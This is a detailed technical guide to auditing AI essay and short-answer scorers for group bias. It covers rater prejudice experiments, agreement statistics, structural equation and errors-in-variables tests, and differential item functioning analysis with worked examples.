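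Every SMD depends on the human scores, so the auditor has to examine the raters too. Some raters are more severe than others, meaning they give lower scores to the same work, and high agreement does not rule this out. As *Rating, Judges and Fairness* explains, a program that looks only for disagreement will treat the ratings of two severe judges as equivalent to those of two lenient ones. One pair of raters might give an essay two 3s and another pair might give it two 4s, with perfect agreement within each pair.

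If the program assigns raters at random, each group gets its share of severe raters and the group averages remain comparable. If raters work through the essays school by school, one severe rater may score most of a small group. The auditor could then mistake that rater's severity for a difference between groups.

Random assignment does not help when a rater is more severe toward one group than toward another, which psychometricians call differential rater functioning. The usual tool for studying raters is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. It separates the writer's ability from the difficulty of the task and the severity of the rater:

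ln(P(k) / P(k−1)) = θ − d − s − t(k)

P(k) is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, θ is the writer's ability, d is the difficulty of the task, s is the rater's severity, and t(k) is the difficulty of getting a k instead of the score below it. Suppose a rater is deciding between a 4 and a 5, and θ − d − t(5) is 0.5. A rater of average severity (s = 0) will choose the 5 about 62 percent of the time, compared with about 38 percent for a rater with a severity of 1.

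To look for differential rater functioning, the analyst adds a term to the model for each combination of rater and group. Without these terms, the model assumes that each rater is equally severe toward everyone, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic where raters are biased.

The model measures each rater only against the others. One rater in twenty who is harsh toward second-language writers will stand out, but if all twenty are equally harsh, the model will underestimate those writers' ability. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) notes that a simple form of the model assumes that all judges are competent, even if some pass more students than others. An alternative, the hierarchical rater model, treats ratings as imperfect indicators of an essay's "true" category. But it infers that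 category from the same ratings, so a bias that all the raters share will distort its estimates too.

### Experiments on human raters

Researchers can detect a shared prejudice by showing different raters the same essay and changing only the clues to the writer's group. In an experiment by Quinn (2022), more than 1,500 teachers judged a short text, in a child's handwriting, about a second grader's weekend. According to Education Week (2020), one version mentioned a brother named Dashawn and the other a brother named Connor. About 35 percent of teachers judged the Connor version to be at or above grade level, and nearly 31 percent did so for the Dashawn version. Quinn puts the difference at 4.7 percentage points. When teachers used a rubric with specific criteria, they gave the two versions essentially the same grades.

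The National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ) reports that the gap was 8 points among white teachers and that Black and Latino teachers showed no apparent bias. Those comparisons were exploratory and used smaller samples, so they are weaker evidence than the overall result. The text was also only 22 words long, according to The Hechinger Report, so teachers had little to base their ratings on besides their expectations.

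*Discrimination in grading* (Sprietsma, 2012) found a similar effect among primary school teachers in Germany. Sprietsma randomly put Turkish or German first names on the same essays, and those with Turkish names got significantly worse grades. The teachers also recommended the supposedly Turkish pupils for lower types of secondary school.

Dialect is harder to remove from essays than names because it is part of the writing. Johnson and VanBrackle (2012), in *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment*, tested how dialect affects ratings during a real exam that Georgia's public university students had to pass. They took a failing essay, a passing essay and a high-passing essay, corrected the surface errors, and made three versions of each. Every version had eight departures from standard English, typical of African American English in one, second-language writers in another, and writers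 of standard English in the third. The administrator added the nine essays to the normal online scoring, so the raters did not know they were part of a study. The analysis used 358 ratings.

The table gives the odds that the African American English version would fail, relative to the odds for the other two versions of the same essay.

| Original essay | Compared with second-language version | Compared with standard English version |
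|---|---|---|
| Failing | 4.2 | No significant difference reported |
| Passing | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| High-passing | 4.2 | 9.1 |

The paper describes these figures as how many times as likely an essay was to fail, but they are ratios of odds, not of probabilities. If 20 percent of raters failed the standard version, an odds ratio of 6.1 would mean that about 60 percent failed the dialect version, or three times as many. The effect is still very large. However, the researchers used only three essays, and they acknowledge that raters may have considered the dialect features more serious than errors such as a comma splice, regardless of who wrote them.

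The evidence on first language is mixed. Johnson and VanBrackle conclude that raters were lenient toward second-language errors, but cite two earlier studies that agree and two that found the opposite. Their own figures show leniency mainly in comparison with African American English. For the high-passing essay, the two odds ratios imply that the second-language version had about twice the standard version's odds of failing.

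The large penalty found in the experiment may be smaller in ordinary essays. Zeni worked with six secondary teachers who wanted to know why Black students scored below white students on their district's writing assessment. Most Black students with low-scoring papers used no more than one dialect feature per page, and the teachers concluded that dialect was not the key issue. But they compared finished papers and did not test whether raters would have scored the same papers higher without those features.

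### Prejudices that all raters share

Johnson and McCaffrey note that if a program assigns raters at random, human ratings are necessarily independent of group among essays with the same true score. This follows from defining the true score as the raters' own average, so it is not evidence that the ratings are fair. A randomly chosen rater may score an essay above or below that average, but the direction is random and so cannot depend on the writer's group.

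Suppose every rater takes half a point off any essay in a certain dialect. An essay whose content and organization deserve a 4 then has a true score of 3.5. Raters will give it 3.5 on average, as they do other essays whose true score is 3.5, so the ratings will pass the test. ETS notes in a footnote to its guidance on scoring that an error all raters make does not show up as a difference between any two raters' scores.

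An AI scorer that copies this penalty will look fair, because it gives the essay the same 3.5. A scorer that doesn't apply the penalty will give it a 4 and appear to favor the dialect's writers by half a point. If the auditor then adjusts that scorer to match the human ratings, the auditor will introduce the bias. This mistake could easily happen with an LLM that scores from a rubric and wasn't trained on these raters' scores.

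An auditor with enough double ratings from each group can detect a prejudice that only some raters hold, because it makes raters disagree more. If 30 percent of raters take a full point off dialect essays, the average score on those essays falls by 0.3 points and the error variance rises by 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. In the earlier example, the error variance would go from 0.40 to 0.61. If every rater takes off 0.3 points, the average falls by the same amount but the error variance does not change.

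### Checking the raters' shared standard

Testing programs often have a panel of senior raters agree on scores for selected essays, then use those essays to train other raters and check their work. ETS advises programs to choose sample essays that reflect the test takers' backgrounds and to document the panel's qualifications. Training brings raters closer to the panel's standard, so it may not remove a prejudice the panel shares, although ETS maintains that good training can remove raters' biases. In Georgia, the scoring system included hidden essays with known scores and locked out raters who misjudged too many. The raters in the dialect experiment worked under that system and still penalized African American English. A panel is more useful if it includes people who know the dialect and if its members explain each deduction in terms of the rubric.

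New raters can also score the essays without names or other information about the writers. This removes the kind of bias that Quinn and Sprietsma found, but the language of the essay may still reveal the writer's background. *Bias in the writing of prose and its appraisal* (McArthur, 1981) reports a study in which two raters from a Hispanic background and two from other backgrounds scored 100 essays blind. On several subscales, the scores depended on the combination of the student's ethnicity and the rater's. Four raters are too few to separate the effect of background from individual habits, but the result shows that hiding names does not guarantee equal treatment.

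Auditors can test how raters respond to the language itself by repeating the Georgia experiment on a larger scale. They take real essays, have an editor change only the dialect features, and send the two versions to different raters. With an error variance of 0.4 per rating, about 310 essays are enough to estimate the average penalty to within 0.1 points, if the penalty is about the same for every essay. This method can reveal a prejudice that every rater shares, but not whether the penalty is justified, because a test of standard written English may legitimately take off points for nonstandard grammar. The auditor has to judge that from the definition of the construct, and then check whether other writers lose as many points for equally serious departures from the standard.

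Outside criteria can help check the human ratings when they do not depend on the same raters. Later grades in writing courses may show that the raters underestimated a group, but professors may share the raters' prejudices, so equal grades would not show that the raters were fair. A multiple-choice writing test has no raters, but it measures editing more than composition, and its questions may also be biased. ETS recommends that an outside criterion meet the same quality standards as the scores it is used to check.

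If the checks find an unjustified penalty, the auditor should have raters rescore the affected essays under clearer rules before comparing their scores with the AI scores. If rescoring is impossible, the comparison can still show whether the AI scorer treats a group differently than the raters do, but it cannot show that either treatment is fair.

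## Comparing AI scores with human scores, group by group

If the human ratings pass these checks, the auditor can compare them with the AI scores in each group. Most testing programs use exact agreement, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and the standardized mean difference (SMD). An AI scorer can do well on all three and still give one group lower scores for equally good essays. It can also fail even though it treats all groups alike.

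### Agreement within each group

According to Johnson and McCaffrey, PARCC's rules for accepting an AI scorer combine fixed minimums with a comparison between the AI scorer and a second human.

| Statistic | Minimum between AI and human | Largest permitted shortfall from human-human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 65% | 5.25 percentage points |
| QWK | .40 | .10 |
| Correlation | .70 | .10 |

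According to Pearson's *Final Technical Report for 2017 Administration* (2018), PARCC's human raters had to meet the same 65 percent standard on essays with known scores. The rules test the AI scorer's accuracy, meaning whether it predicts a human rating about as well as another human does. They do not mention groups, so they do not test fairness.

Texas applies similar rules to each group. In spring 2024 its reading and language arts tests produced 9.69 million written responses, and the AI scorer alone gave about 72 percent of them their final scores. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* compares AI and human scores on a random sample of about 10 percent. It reports results for female, male, Black, Latino and white students, for economically disadvantaged students, and for emergent bilingual students, who are still learning English. For short answers,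 Texas uses PARCC's limits on the shortfall in exact agreement and QWK. Essays need a QWK of at least .70, and every SMD must be within 0.15. The only failures were in exact agreement, on one two-point question each for male students and emergent bilingual students.

These results are less reassuring than they look. Correlation cannot detect a constant penalty at all: if an AI scorer takes half a point off every essay from one group, the correlation within that group stays the same. QWK does fall, but perhaps not by much. It can be written as

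QWK = 2 × covariance of M and H / (variance of M + variance of H + squared difference between their averages)

Suppose the two sets of scores within a group each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8. QWK is .80 without the penalty and .71 with it, which still meets the .70 standard.

QWK also depends on how much the quality of the essays varies within a group. If human and AI scores each equal the true score plus random error with a variance of 0.2, QWK is .80 in a group whose true scores have a variance of 0.8 and .60 in a group whose true scores have a variance of 0.3, even though the scoring errors are the same size in both groups. A low QWK may therefore mean only that the group's members write about equally well.

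When an AI system assigns categories that have no order, average scores are meaningless, so the only option is to measure its agreement with human raters. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) concerns one such system, which sorts turns in a conversation into types. It compares how AI-human agreement varies across groups with how agreement between two human raters varies, and it cautions that consistency across groups is not fairness in the psychometric sense.

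### The standardized mean difference

The SMD measures how far a group's average AI score is from its average human score, in standard deviations. Correlation does not detect this shift. The usual limit for a group is 0.10, but Texas used 0.15, the looser limit that Williamson and colleagues set for all test takers together. The result can also depend on which standard deviation is used. If a group's average AI score is 0.08 points too low, dividing by an overall standard deviation of 1.0 gives an SMD of −0.08, which is within the 0.10 limit, but dividing by the group's own standard deviation of 0.7 gives −0.11, which exceeds it. The auditor should choose the standard deviation before seeing the scores.

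The SMD compares averages for whole groups, while separation concerns essays with the same true score. The two can lead to different conclusions when groups differ in how well they write. Researchers still treat the SMD as a measure of bias. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025), for example, describes it as one for any group that is well represented in the data.

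### Why an unbiased scorer can fail

Suppose a developer fits a scorer by regression so that its squared errors are as small as possible. Let r be the correlation between the AI score M and the true score T, and measure both from the average for all test takers, so that an average essay has T = 0. The slope of M on T is

slope = r × (standard deviation of M / standard deviation of T)

For the best linear predictor, the standard deviation of M is r times the standard deviation of T, so the slope is r². If r² is 0.80, an essay 1 point above or below average gets an AI score only 0.80 points above or below average. The scorer's features capture only part of what the raters judge, so scoring essays closer to the average reduces its errors.

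If this relationship is the same in every group, so that the scorer satisfies separation, a group with an average true score of μ will have these averages:

average AI score = r² × μ

average human score = μ

gap = (r² − 1) × μ

With a standard deviation of 1, the gap equals the SMD. For a group 0.6 above average, the SMD is (0.80 − 1) × 0.6, or −0.12. The auditor would flag the scorer for bias against the group, although it scores the group's essays the same way as everyone else's. If the scorer were actually biased by 0.12 in the group's favor, the SMD would be zero and the auditor would not flag it.

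| Group's average true score | Real bias | SMD | Within 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 above average | None | −0.12 | No |
| 0.6 above average | +0.12 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.6 below average | None | +0.12 | No |
| 0.6 below average | −0.12 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.6 below average | −0.20 | −0.08 | Yes |

The last two rows are the most worrying because groups with worse schooling often have below-average scores. A scorer of this kind could take from 0.02 to 0.22 points off such a group's essays and still pass.

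The auditor can estimate r² by squaring the correlation between AI and human scores and dividing the result by the correlation between two human ratings. For the best linear predictor, r² equals the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), the share of the variation in true scores that the AI scores account for. A test question can have a high QWK but a low PRMSE. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) mentions one with a QWK of .86, an SMD of .01 and a PRMSE of .25.

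Developers often stretch AI scores to have the same average and standard deviation as the human scores, as ETS did when Williamson and colleagues proposed their limit. The gap then becomes

gap = (r / r_H − 1) × μ

where r_H is the correlation between a single human rating and the true score. The gap disappears only if the AI scorer is exactly as accurate as one human rater. If the scorer is more accurate, the error changes direction. With r² at 0.90 and a human reliability of .60, a group 0.6 below average would have an SMD of about −0.13 and appear to suffer from bias. A prompted LLM need not follow either formula, because nobody fitted it to the human scores. The same problem arises, however, whenever its scores rise by more or less than a point for each point of true score.

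Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, demonstrated the problem with an artificial scorer. They took real human scores, from 1 to 4, for answers on a test of spoken English, added random noise to each score, and used regression to predict the human score from the result. The scorer had no information about anyone's native language, and its scores correlated .83 with the human ones. It still failed the 0.10 check for German speakers (−0.13) and Japanese speakers (+0.11). The German speakers had the highest average human score, 3.35, and the Japanese speakers the lowest, 2.29. When the researchers drew a sample in which every language group had the same distribution of human scores, all the SMDs fell below 0.02.

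A large SMD is still useful to the auditor. If this artificial scorer replaced the raters, German speakers' average would fall from 3.35 to 3.16, which matters to anyone comparing old scores with new ones. The large SMD also indicates a failure of sufficiency, because among people with the same AI score, the German speakers would tend to have higher true scores. But Loukina and colleagues point out that it would be a waste of time to look for peculiarities in how the scorer handles German speakers. The developers would need to make the scorer more accurate for everyone, especially near the ends of the scale.

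### RSMTool

Auditors can calculate most of these statistics with RSMTool, a free program from ETS. It works with scores from any AI system, so auditors do not need access to the vendor's model. Madnani, Loukina and colleagues introduced the program in *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* (2017). They say that its results only suggest possible bias and that a flagged difference needs further review.

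RSMTool stopped using the old SMD for groups in version 7.0 because it was very sensitive to the distribution of scores, according to the tool's *Evaluation Metrics*. The replacement measures how many standard deviations each AI score is from the average AI score, does the same for the human scores, and then compares the two within each group. This amounts to stretching the AI scores to match the human ones, so it is also misleading unless the AI is exactly as accurate as a single human rater.

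RSMTool also reports three measures that Loukina and colleagues proposed. Overall score accuracy is the share of the variation in squared errors that group membership explains. Overall score difference is the same share for signed errors. Conditional score difference is the share of the variation in signed errors that group membership explains after controlling for each response's human score. This last measure comes closest to separation, but it treats a single human rating as the true score.

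### Why matching on a human score can mislead

An auditor might try to avoid the problem with averages by comparing essays with the same human score. The natural method is a regression that predicts the AI score from the human score and the writer's group. If AI scores differ between groups at the same human score, the AI scorer seems biased.

Consider a perfect AI scorer, whose score always equals the true score. The reference group has an average true score of 4.0 and the focal group an average of 3.4, and the reliability of a human rating within each group is .7. When a rater gives an essay a 4, the best estimate of its true score is

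0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × group average

Among essays that human raters scored 4, the average true score is 4.00 for the reference group and 3.82 for the focal group. A 4 is unusually high for the focal group, so more of its 4s went to essays that the rater happened to score too high. A perfect scorer, which gives every essay its true score, therefore appears in the regression to take 0.18 points off the focal group's essays.

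In general,

false group effect = slope of M on T × (1 − reliability within groups) × difference in average true scores

Averaging more ratings per essay reduces the false effect, from 0.18 to about 0.11 with two ratings and about 0.06 with four. A larger sample does not reduce it; it only makes the estimate of 0.18 more precise and therefore more convincing.

The two methods can err in opposite directions on the same data. Loukina and colleagues tested a real speech scorer and found that switching from human to machine scores lowered German speakers' scores by 0.11 points relative to Spanish speakers'. When speakers were matched on human score, the scorer appeared to favor German speakers by 0.16 points. A rough calculation from the paper's figures suggests that both results may be mostly artifacts. The estimated r² is .71² / .66, or about 0.76, and German speakers' average human score was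 0.43 points higher than Spanish speakers'. An unbiased scorer with that r² would show a gap of about −0.10 in the simple comparison and, with a reliability of about .57 within language groups, about +0.14 after matching.

The results for Japanese speakers are harder to explain by error in the human scores alone. After matching, they scored 0.33 points below Spanish speakers, but that error would account for only about 0.21 points. The remaining 0.12 or so could be real bias.

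### The structural equation test

Johnson and McCaffrey propose two tests that allow for error in the human ratings. Both require a second human rating for some responses. The first uses a structural equation model, a set of linked regression equations that can include an unobserved quantity, here the true score.

The auditor first uses the double ratings to estimate the error in the human scores. The model then estimates a separate average and variance of true scores for each group, so a real difference in writing skill does not count as bias. Finally, it relates the AI score to the true score:

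M = intercept + loading × T + error

The loading is how many points the AI score rises for each additional point of true score. Separation requires the intercept, the loading and the error variance to be the same in every group. A lower intercept means the scorer takes the same number of points off all of a group's essays. A lower loading means it distinguishes less between the group's good and bad essays, so strong writers lose points and weak writers gain them. A larger error variance means its scores are less precise for that group. The SMD can be zero even when the loading or the error variance differs between groups.

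The auditor fits the model twice, once letting all three parameters differ between groups and once forcing them to be equal. The second version always fits worse, but if separation holds, the loss of fit should follow a chi-squared distribution with 3 × (K − 1) degrees of freedom, where K is the number of groups. A loss much larger than this distribution predicts is evidence that the scorer treats the groups differently.

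A significant result does not show whether the difference is large enough to matter. For each group the auditor therefore calculates

effect = (group's loading − average loading) × group's average true score + (group's intercept − average intercept)

Suppose a group's average true score is 0.6 below the overall average, its loading is 0.75 compared with an average of 0.80, and its intercept is 0.05 lower than average. The effect is only (−0.05) × (−0.6) − 0.05, or −0.02, but a member of the group whose essay is 1 point above the overall average loses 0.10 points. The auditor should therefore report the loadings and intercepts as well as the effect.

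Some testing programs already have the data for this comparison. Two people score each essay that Texas sends for human scoring, so the state's 2024 random sample contained nearly 290,000 essays with two human scores each.

### Errors-in-variables regression

The second test keeps the regression on human score and group but corrects it for rater error. In the example of the perfect scorer, suppose that human scores within each group have a variance of 1.0, of which 0.3 is error. The covariance between AI and human scores is then 0.7. Ordinary regression calculates the slope and the group effect as follows:

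slope = 0.7 / 1.0 = 0.7

group effect = 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.18

The covariance is correct, because the raters' random errors are unrelated to the AI score. The variance is too large, because it includes those errors. The auditor estimates the error variance from the double ratings and subtracts it:

slope = 0.7 / (1.0 − 0.3) = 1.0

group effect = 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.6 = 0

The false effect disappears. With several groups, the auditor makes the same subtraction in the regression's matrix, then tests whether all the group effects are zero, using K − 1 degrees of freedom.

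This method assumes the same loading in every group, so it tests only for a difference in the average AI score at a given true score. It may miss a group whose strong writers lose as much as its weak writers gain. Unlike the standard version of the structural equation test, it doesn't require scores to follow a normal distribution.

Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022) offer another correction in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*. It matches essays on a combination of the human and AI scores designed to contain all the available information about the true score. Nobody has yet established which of the three methods works best in which conditions.

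### An application to three reading questions

Johnson and McCaffrey tried both tests on three questions from a large reading test for middle school students, all about a passage on an animal species. Question 1 asked for one piece of evidence for a claim and question 2 asked for two, both scored on a three-point scale. Question 3 asked students to argue which of two positions was more persuasive, and was scored on a four-point scale. The first two questions had about 18,500 responses each. The AI scorer was a simple regression whose inputs were the pairs of adjacent characters that appeared in the response. Each response got its score from a version of the scorer that had not been trained on it.

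| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two human ratings | .91 | .91 | .88 |
| Correlation between AI and human scores | .84 | .79 | .74 |
| QWK | .83 | .77 | .71 |
| PRMSE | .78 | .68 | .62 |
| Structural equation test (18 degrees of freedom) | 84.5 | 139.8 | 396.4 |
| Errors-in-variables test (6 degrees of freedom) | 17.5 | 9.9 | 212.5 |
| Largest gap between two groups, in points | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
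| Largest gap, in standard deviations of AI scores | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The students belonged to seven racial and ethnic groups. Five of the six test results are significant at the 1 percent level; the exception is the errors-in-variables test for question 2 (p = .13). Johnson and McCaffrey suggest that this test may be less powerful. Another possible reason is that the groups differed on question 2 mainly in loading or error variance, which only the structural equation test covers.

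With samples this large, even small differences are statistically significant, so the size of the gaps matters more. On questions 1 and 2, the largest gap is about 0.05 points. On question 3, Asian students got 0.22 points more from the AI scorer than American Indian and Alaska Native students whose responses had the same true score. Relative to the average student, the scorer also underscored Black students by about 0.08 points and Hispanic students by 0.06, and overscored white students by 0.04.

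The accuracy statistics do little to reveal this. Question 3 passes the usual .70 standard for QWK. It would fail PARCC's limit on the loss of correlation, but so would question 2, where the gaps between groups are small. The SMD would also be hard to interpret, because with a PRMSE of .62, even an unbiased scorer would show an SMD of about −0.23 for a group 0.6 standard deviations above average.

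### What the tests assume

Both tests assume the human ratings are fair, so neither can detect a prejudice that the raters share and the AI scorer has copied. They also assume the auditor has estimated the rater error correctly. In the example of the perfect scorer, suppose the auditor estimates the error variance as 0.2 when it is 0.3. The corrected slope is then 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875, leaving a false group effect of 0.075. An estimate of 0.4 would produce a false effect of 0.10 in the opposite direction. Such mistakes can occur if the double ratings are few or badly collected.

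Rater errors must also be unrelated to the AI scores, which is another reason to leave out essays the developer used to build the scorer. About one in six essays in the Texas sample came from the set used to build and check the final scorer, so results for the whole sample may be slightly too favorable.

The structural equation test also assumes that raters are equally consistent for every group. If they are less consistent for the focal group, the model will count some of their error as variation in true scores. That makes the group's loading look too low, and the auditor may blame the AI scorer for the raters' inconsistency. With enough double ratings from each group, the auditor can estimate each group's error variance separately.

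The comparison also assumes that AI scores rise in a straight line with true scores. On a six-point scale they may level off near the top, because no essay can get more than a 6. A group with many excellent writers will then seem to lose points, although excellent writers in other groups lose just as many. The auditor can check for this by plotting average AI scores against average human ratings. If the line bends, the auditor can fit a curve or compare groups within a narrower range of scores. Rounding AI scores to whole numbers discards information, so the auditor should request the unrounded scores if the system produces them.

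The application to the reading questions shows some of these problems. For question 3, even the version of the model that lets the groups differ has a misfit statistic of 437 on 27 degrees of freedom, when the value would be near 27 if the model's assumptions held. This misfit makes the p-values less trustworthy, but it does not prove that the estimated gaps are wrong, because scores on a four-point scale cannot follow a normal distribution exactly and a sample of about 16,200 makes small departures visible. The errors-in-variables test, which does not depend on normality, also showed a large difference, and the two results together are better evidence than either alone.

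Neither test has a general limit like the SMD's 0.10. Johnson and McCaffrey recommend setting a limit for each use, based on the stakes, how much the question counts toward the total score, and whether a human also scores the response. A gap of 0.22 points on one question among forty may change few students' results, while the same gap on a single admissions essay could change who gets in.

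## Testing AI-scored tasks for differential item functioning

A bad question, such as the one about the ski resort, lowers both AI and human scores, so comparing the two will not expose it. To detect it, an auditor has to find students who are equally able according to other evidence, such as the rest of the test, and check whether they do equally well on this question. Test developers call this testing for differential item functioning (DIF). The same analysis works on AI-scored answers, and repeating it with human scores helps the auditor tell whether a difference comes from the scorer.

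### Uniform and nonuniform DIF

An item has DIF if people of the same ability tend to score differently on it depending on their group. For an item that people either pass or fail, there is no DIF if the following holds at every level of ability θ:

P(pass | θ, reference group) = P(pass | θ, focal group)

Separation compares essays with the same true score, while DIF compares people with the same ability. A scorer can therefore satisfy separation on an item that has DIF, if the question itself disadvantages one group.

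Nobody can observe ability directly, so the auditor compares people with the same or similar values on a matching variable, usually the score on the whole test.

DIF is uniform if the same group is at a disadvantage at every level of ability. It is nonuniform if the advantage switches from one group to the other as ability rises, as Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) explain in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*. A scorer that takes points off for short words may produce uniform DIF against a group that prefers them. A scorer will produce nonuniform DIF if its scores rise less with ability in one group (a lower loading), which helps that group's weak writers and hurts its strong ones.

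### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The Mantel-Haenszel test came from biostatistics, and Holland and Thayer adapted it for exam questions in the 1980s. Suppose a science exam has a multiple-choice section and one written answer, which an AI scorer marks as pass or fail. The auditor sorts students into three strata by multiple-choice score. Each stratum has 100 students from each group being compared.

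| Multiple-choice score | Reference passes | Focal passes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 20 |
| Middle | 60 | 50 |
| High | 80 | 70 |

The auditor combines the strata into a common odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of passing. N is the number of students in a stratum, here 200.

odds ratio = sum of (reference passes × focal failures / N) / sum of (reference failures × focal passes / N)

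The top sum is (30 × 80 + 60 × 50 + 80 × 30) / 200, or 39. The bottom sum is (70 × 20 + 40 × 50 + 20 × 70) / 200, or 24. The odds ratio is therefore 39 / 24, or 1.625, so the reference group's odds of passing are about 1.6 times those of equally able focal-group students. ETS converts the ratio to a scale on which zero means no DIF and negative values mean that the item is harder for the focal group:

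Δ = −2.35 × ln(1.625) = −1.14

The auditor also checks whether chance could explain the difference. If group made no difference, the reference group would be expected to have half of the passes in each stratum, or 25, 55 and 75. It has five more than that in each, or 15 in all. The test statistic is

chi-square = (15 − 0.5)² / 31.3 = 6.7

The 0.5 is a standard correction for working with whole numbers. The 31.3 is the variance to expect from chance, which the auditor gets by calculating the following for each stratum and adding the results:

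reference students × focal students × passes × failures / (N² × (N − 1))

With one degree of freedom, a chi-square of 6.7 or more would occur about 1 percent of the time if the item had no DIF.

ETS sorts items into three categories by the absolute value of Δ. NAEP's *Categorization of Items According to DIF Criteria* gives the full rules, which include significance tests.

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
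| A (negligible) | Δ is below 1 or does not differ significantly from 0 |
| B (moderate) | Everything else |
| C (large) | Δ is above 1.5 and significantly greater than 1 |

The written answer falls in category B. If half of the reference group passes at some level of ability, just under 40 percent of equally able focal-group members pass at the limit of Δ = −1, and about 35 percent pass at the limit of Δ = −1.5.

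With 300 students per group, the estimate has a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.8, so the true value could be anywhere from −0.3, which is negligible, to −2.0, which is large. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for category C often misses DIF even in large samples. One likely reason is that the rule requires Δ to be significantly beyond −1. In a sample like this one, the estimated Δ must reach about −1.7 to meet that requirement, so an item with a true value of −1.5 would land in category C only about a third of the time.

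### Scoring the same answers by hand

The auditor then has human raters score the same 600 answers. The number of passes in the reference group doesn't change, but 28, 58 and 78 focal-group students now pass. The odds ratio falls to 32.2 / 29.2, or 1.10, and Δ is −0.23. The chi-square is 0.2, and the item is in category A.

Both analyses use the same question, students and matching variable, and differ only in the scorer. If the human ratings are fair, then the AI scoring produced nearly all of the DIF. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025) recommends analyzing human scores for DIF first, then machine scores, and comparing the results.

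| DIF in human scores | DIF in AI scores | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The AI scorer treats the group differently |
| Yes | Yes, about the same | The question, poor matching, or a prejudice the AI scorer copied from the raters |
| Yes | No | The raters are prejudiced, or the AI scorer favors the group enough to offset a bad question |
| No | No | No DIF, or DIF that the analysis cannot detect |

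A change of category is weak evidence by itself, because a shift from −0.98 to −1.02 can move an item from A to B. The auditor should test the difference between the AI and human values of Δ directly, for example by drawing many random samples of the students, with replacement, and calculating both values in each. If the AI value is lower than the human value in nearly all samples, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

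### The logistic regression version

Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF and does not require the auditor to divide students into strata. The model is

ln(P(pass) / P(fail)) = β0 + β1θ + β2G + β3θG

where θ is the matching score and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The coefficient β2 measures the group difference, and β3 measures how that difference changes with ability. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, describes the procedure as a comparison of three models. The auditor first predicts passing from the matching score alone, then adds group, then adds the product of the two. If group improves the prediction, the item has uniform DIF. If the product improves it further, the DIF is nonuniform.

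Matching on the three strata and leaving out β3 gives a β2 of about −0.49 for the AI scores in the science example. Multiplying this by 2.35 gives a Δ of −1.14, the same as before.

Logistic regression has a clearer advantage when the difference between groups changes direction across ability levels. Suppose the reference group again has 30, 60 and 80 passes but the focal group has 40, 60 and 70. The weakest focal-group students do better than their counterparts and the strongest do worse. Both sums in the Mantel-Haenszel formula equal 33, so the odds ratio is exactly 1 and Δ is zero. The logistic regression test of β3 detects the change in direction, with a p-value of about .03.

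Analysts often report the size of DIF in logistic regression as the increase in R², a measure of how well the model predicts the answers. The usual cutoffs are .035 for moderate DIF and .07 for large DIF. Cichrová and colleagues simulated tests with known amounts of DIF and found that these cutoffs correctly classified only 27 percent of the items with uniform DIF, and only 18 percent of those with large DIF. An auditor who uses them could easily dismiss a serious problem as negligible. For uniform DIF, the researchers propose cutoffs of .010 and .021, which correctly classified 63 percent of items. For nonuniform DIF, they propose .002 and .008. They kept the limits of 1 and 1.5 for Δ.

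### Scores with more than two levels

Most AI scorers give more than two possible scores. Converting a six-point scale to pass or fail discards information, and the result may depend on where the auditor draws the line. Ordinal logistic regression avoids this by modeling the odds of getting at least a given score k:

ln(P(score ≥ k) / P(score < k)) = β0(k) + β1θ + β2G + β3θG

Each score level has its own intercept β0, while the other coefficients are the same for all levels and mean what they did before.

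A simpler method is to compare average scores within each stratum and weight the strata by how much of the focal group they contain:

matched difference = sum of (share of focal group in stratum × (focal average − reference average))

Suppose 50 percent of the focal group is in the low stratum, 30 percent in the middle and 20 percent in the high one, and focal-group students in these strata score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 points below their counterparts, respectively. The matched difference is −0.19 points. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores gives an effect size, which testing organizations usually call moderate from 0.17 and strong from 0.25. *Describing and Categorizing DIF in Polytomous Items* (Zwick, Thayer and Mazzeo, 1997) evaluated this statistic and several others. The statistic is usually called the standardized mean difference (SMD). It compares the scores that one scorer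 gives to two groups, unlike the SMD that compares AI scores with human scores.

As with the SMD, the choice of standard deviation matters, because AI scores are often less spread out than human scores. A matched difference of 0.15 points is an effect of 0.15 when divided by a human-score standard deviation of 1.0, but 0.19 when divided by an AI-score standard deviation of 0.8. The AI scorer then appears to add DIF even though the gap in points is the same, so the auditor should also report the gap in points.

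### BERT-scored tests of spoken English

Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias*, applied DIF analysis to an AI scorer of spoken English. Their data came from ELPA21, an English proficiency test run by a group of seven American states, in which human raters scored all spoken answers. They chose one question for grades 2 and 3 that students typically answered in about five seconds. Speech-recognition software produced 9,505 transcripts, and the researchers trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to predict the human score of 0, 1 or 2 from the transcript.

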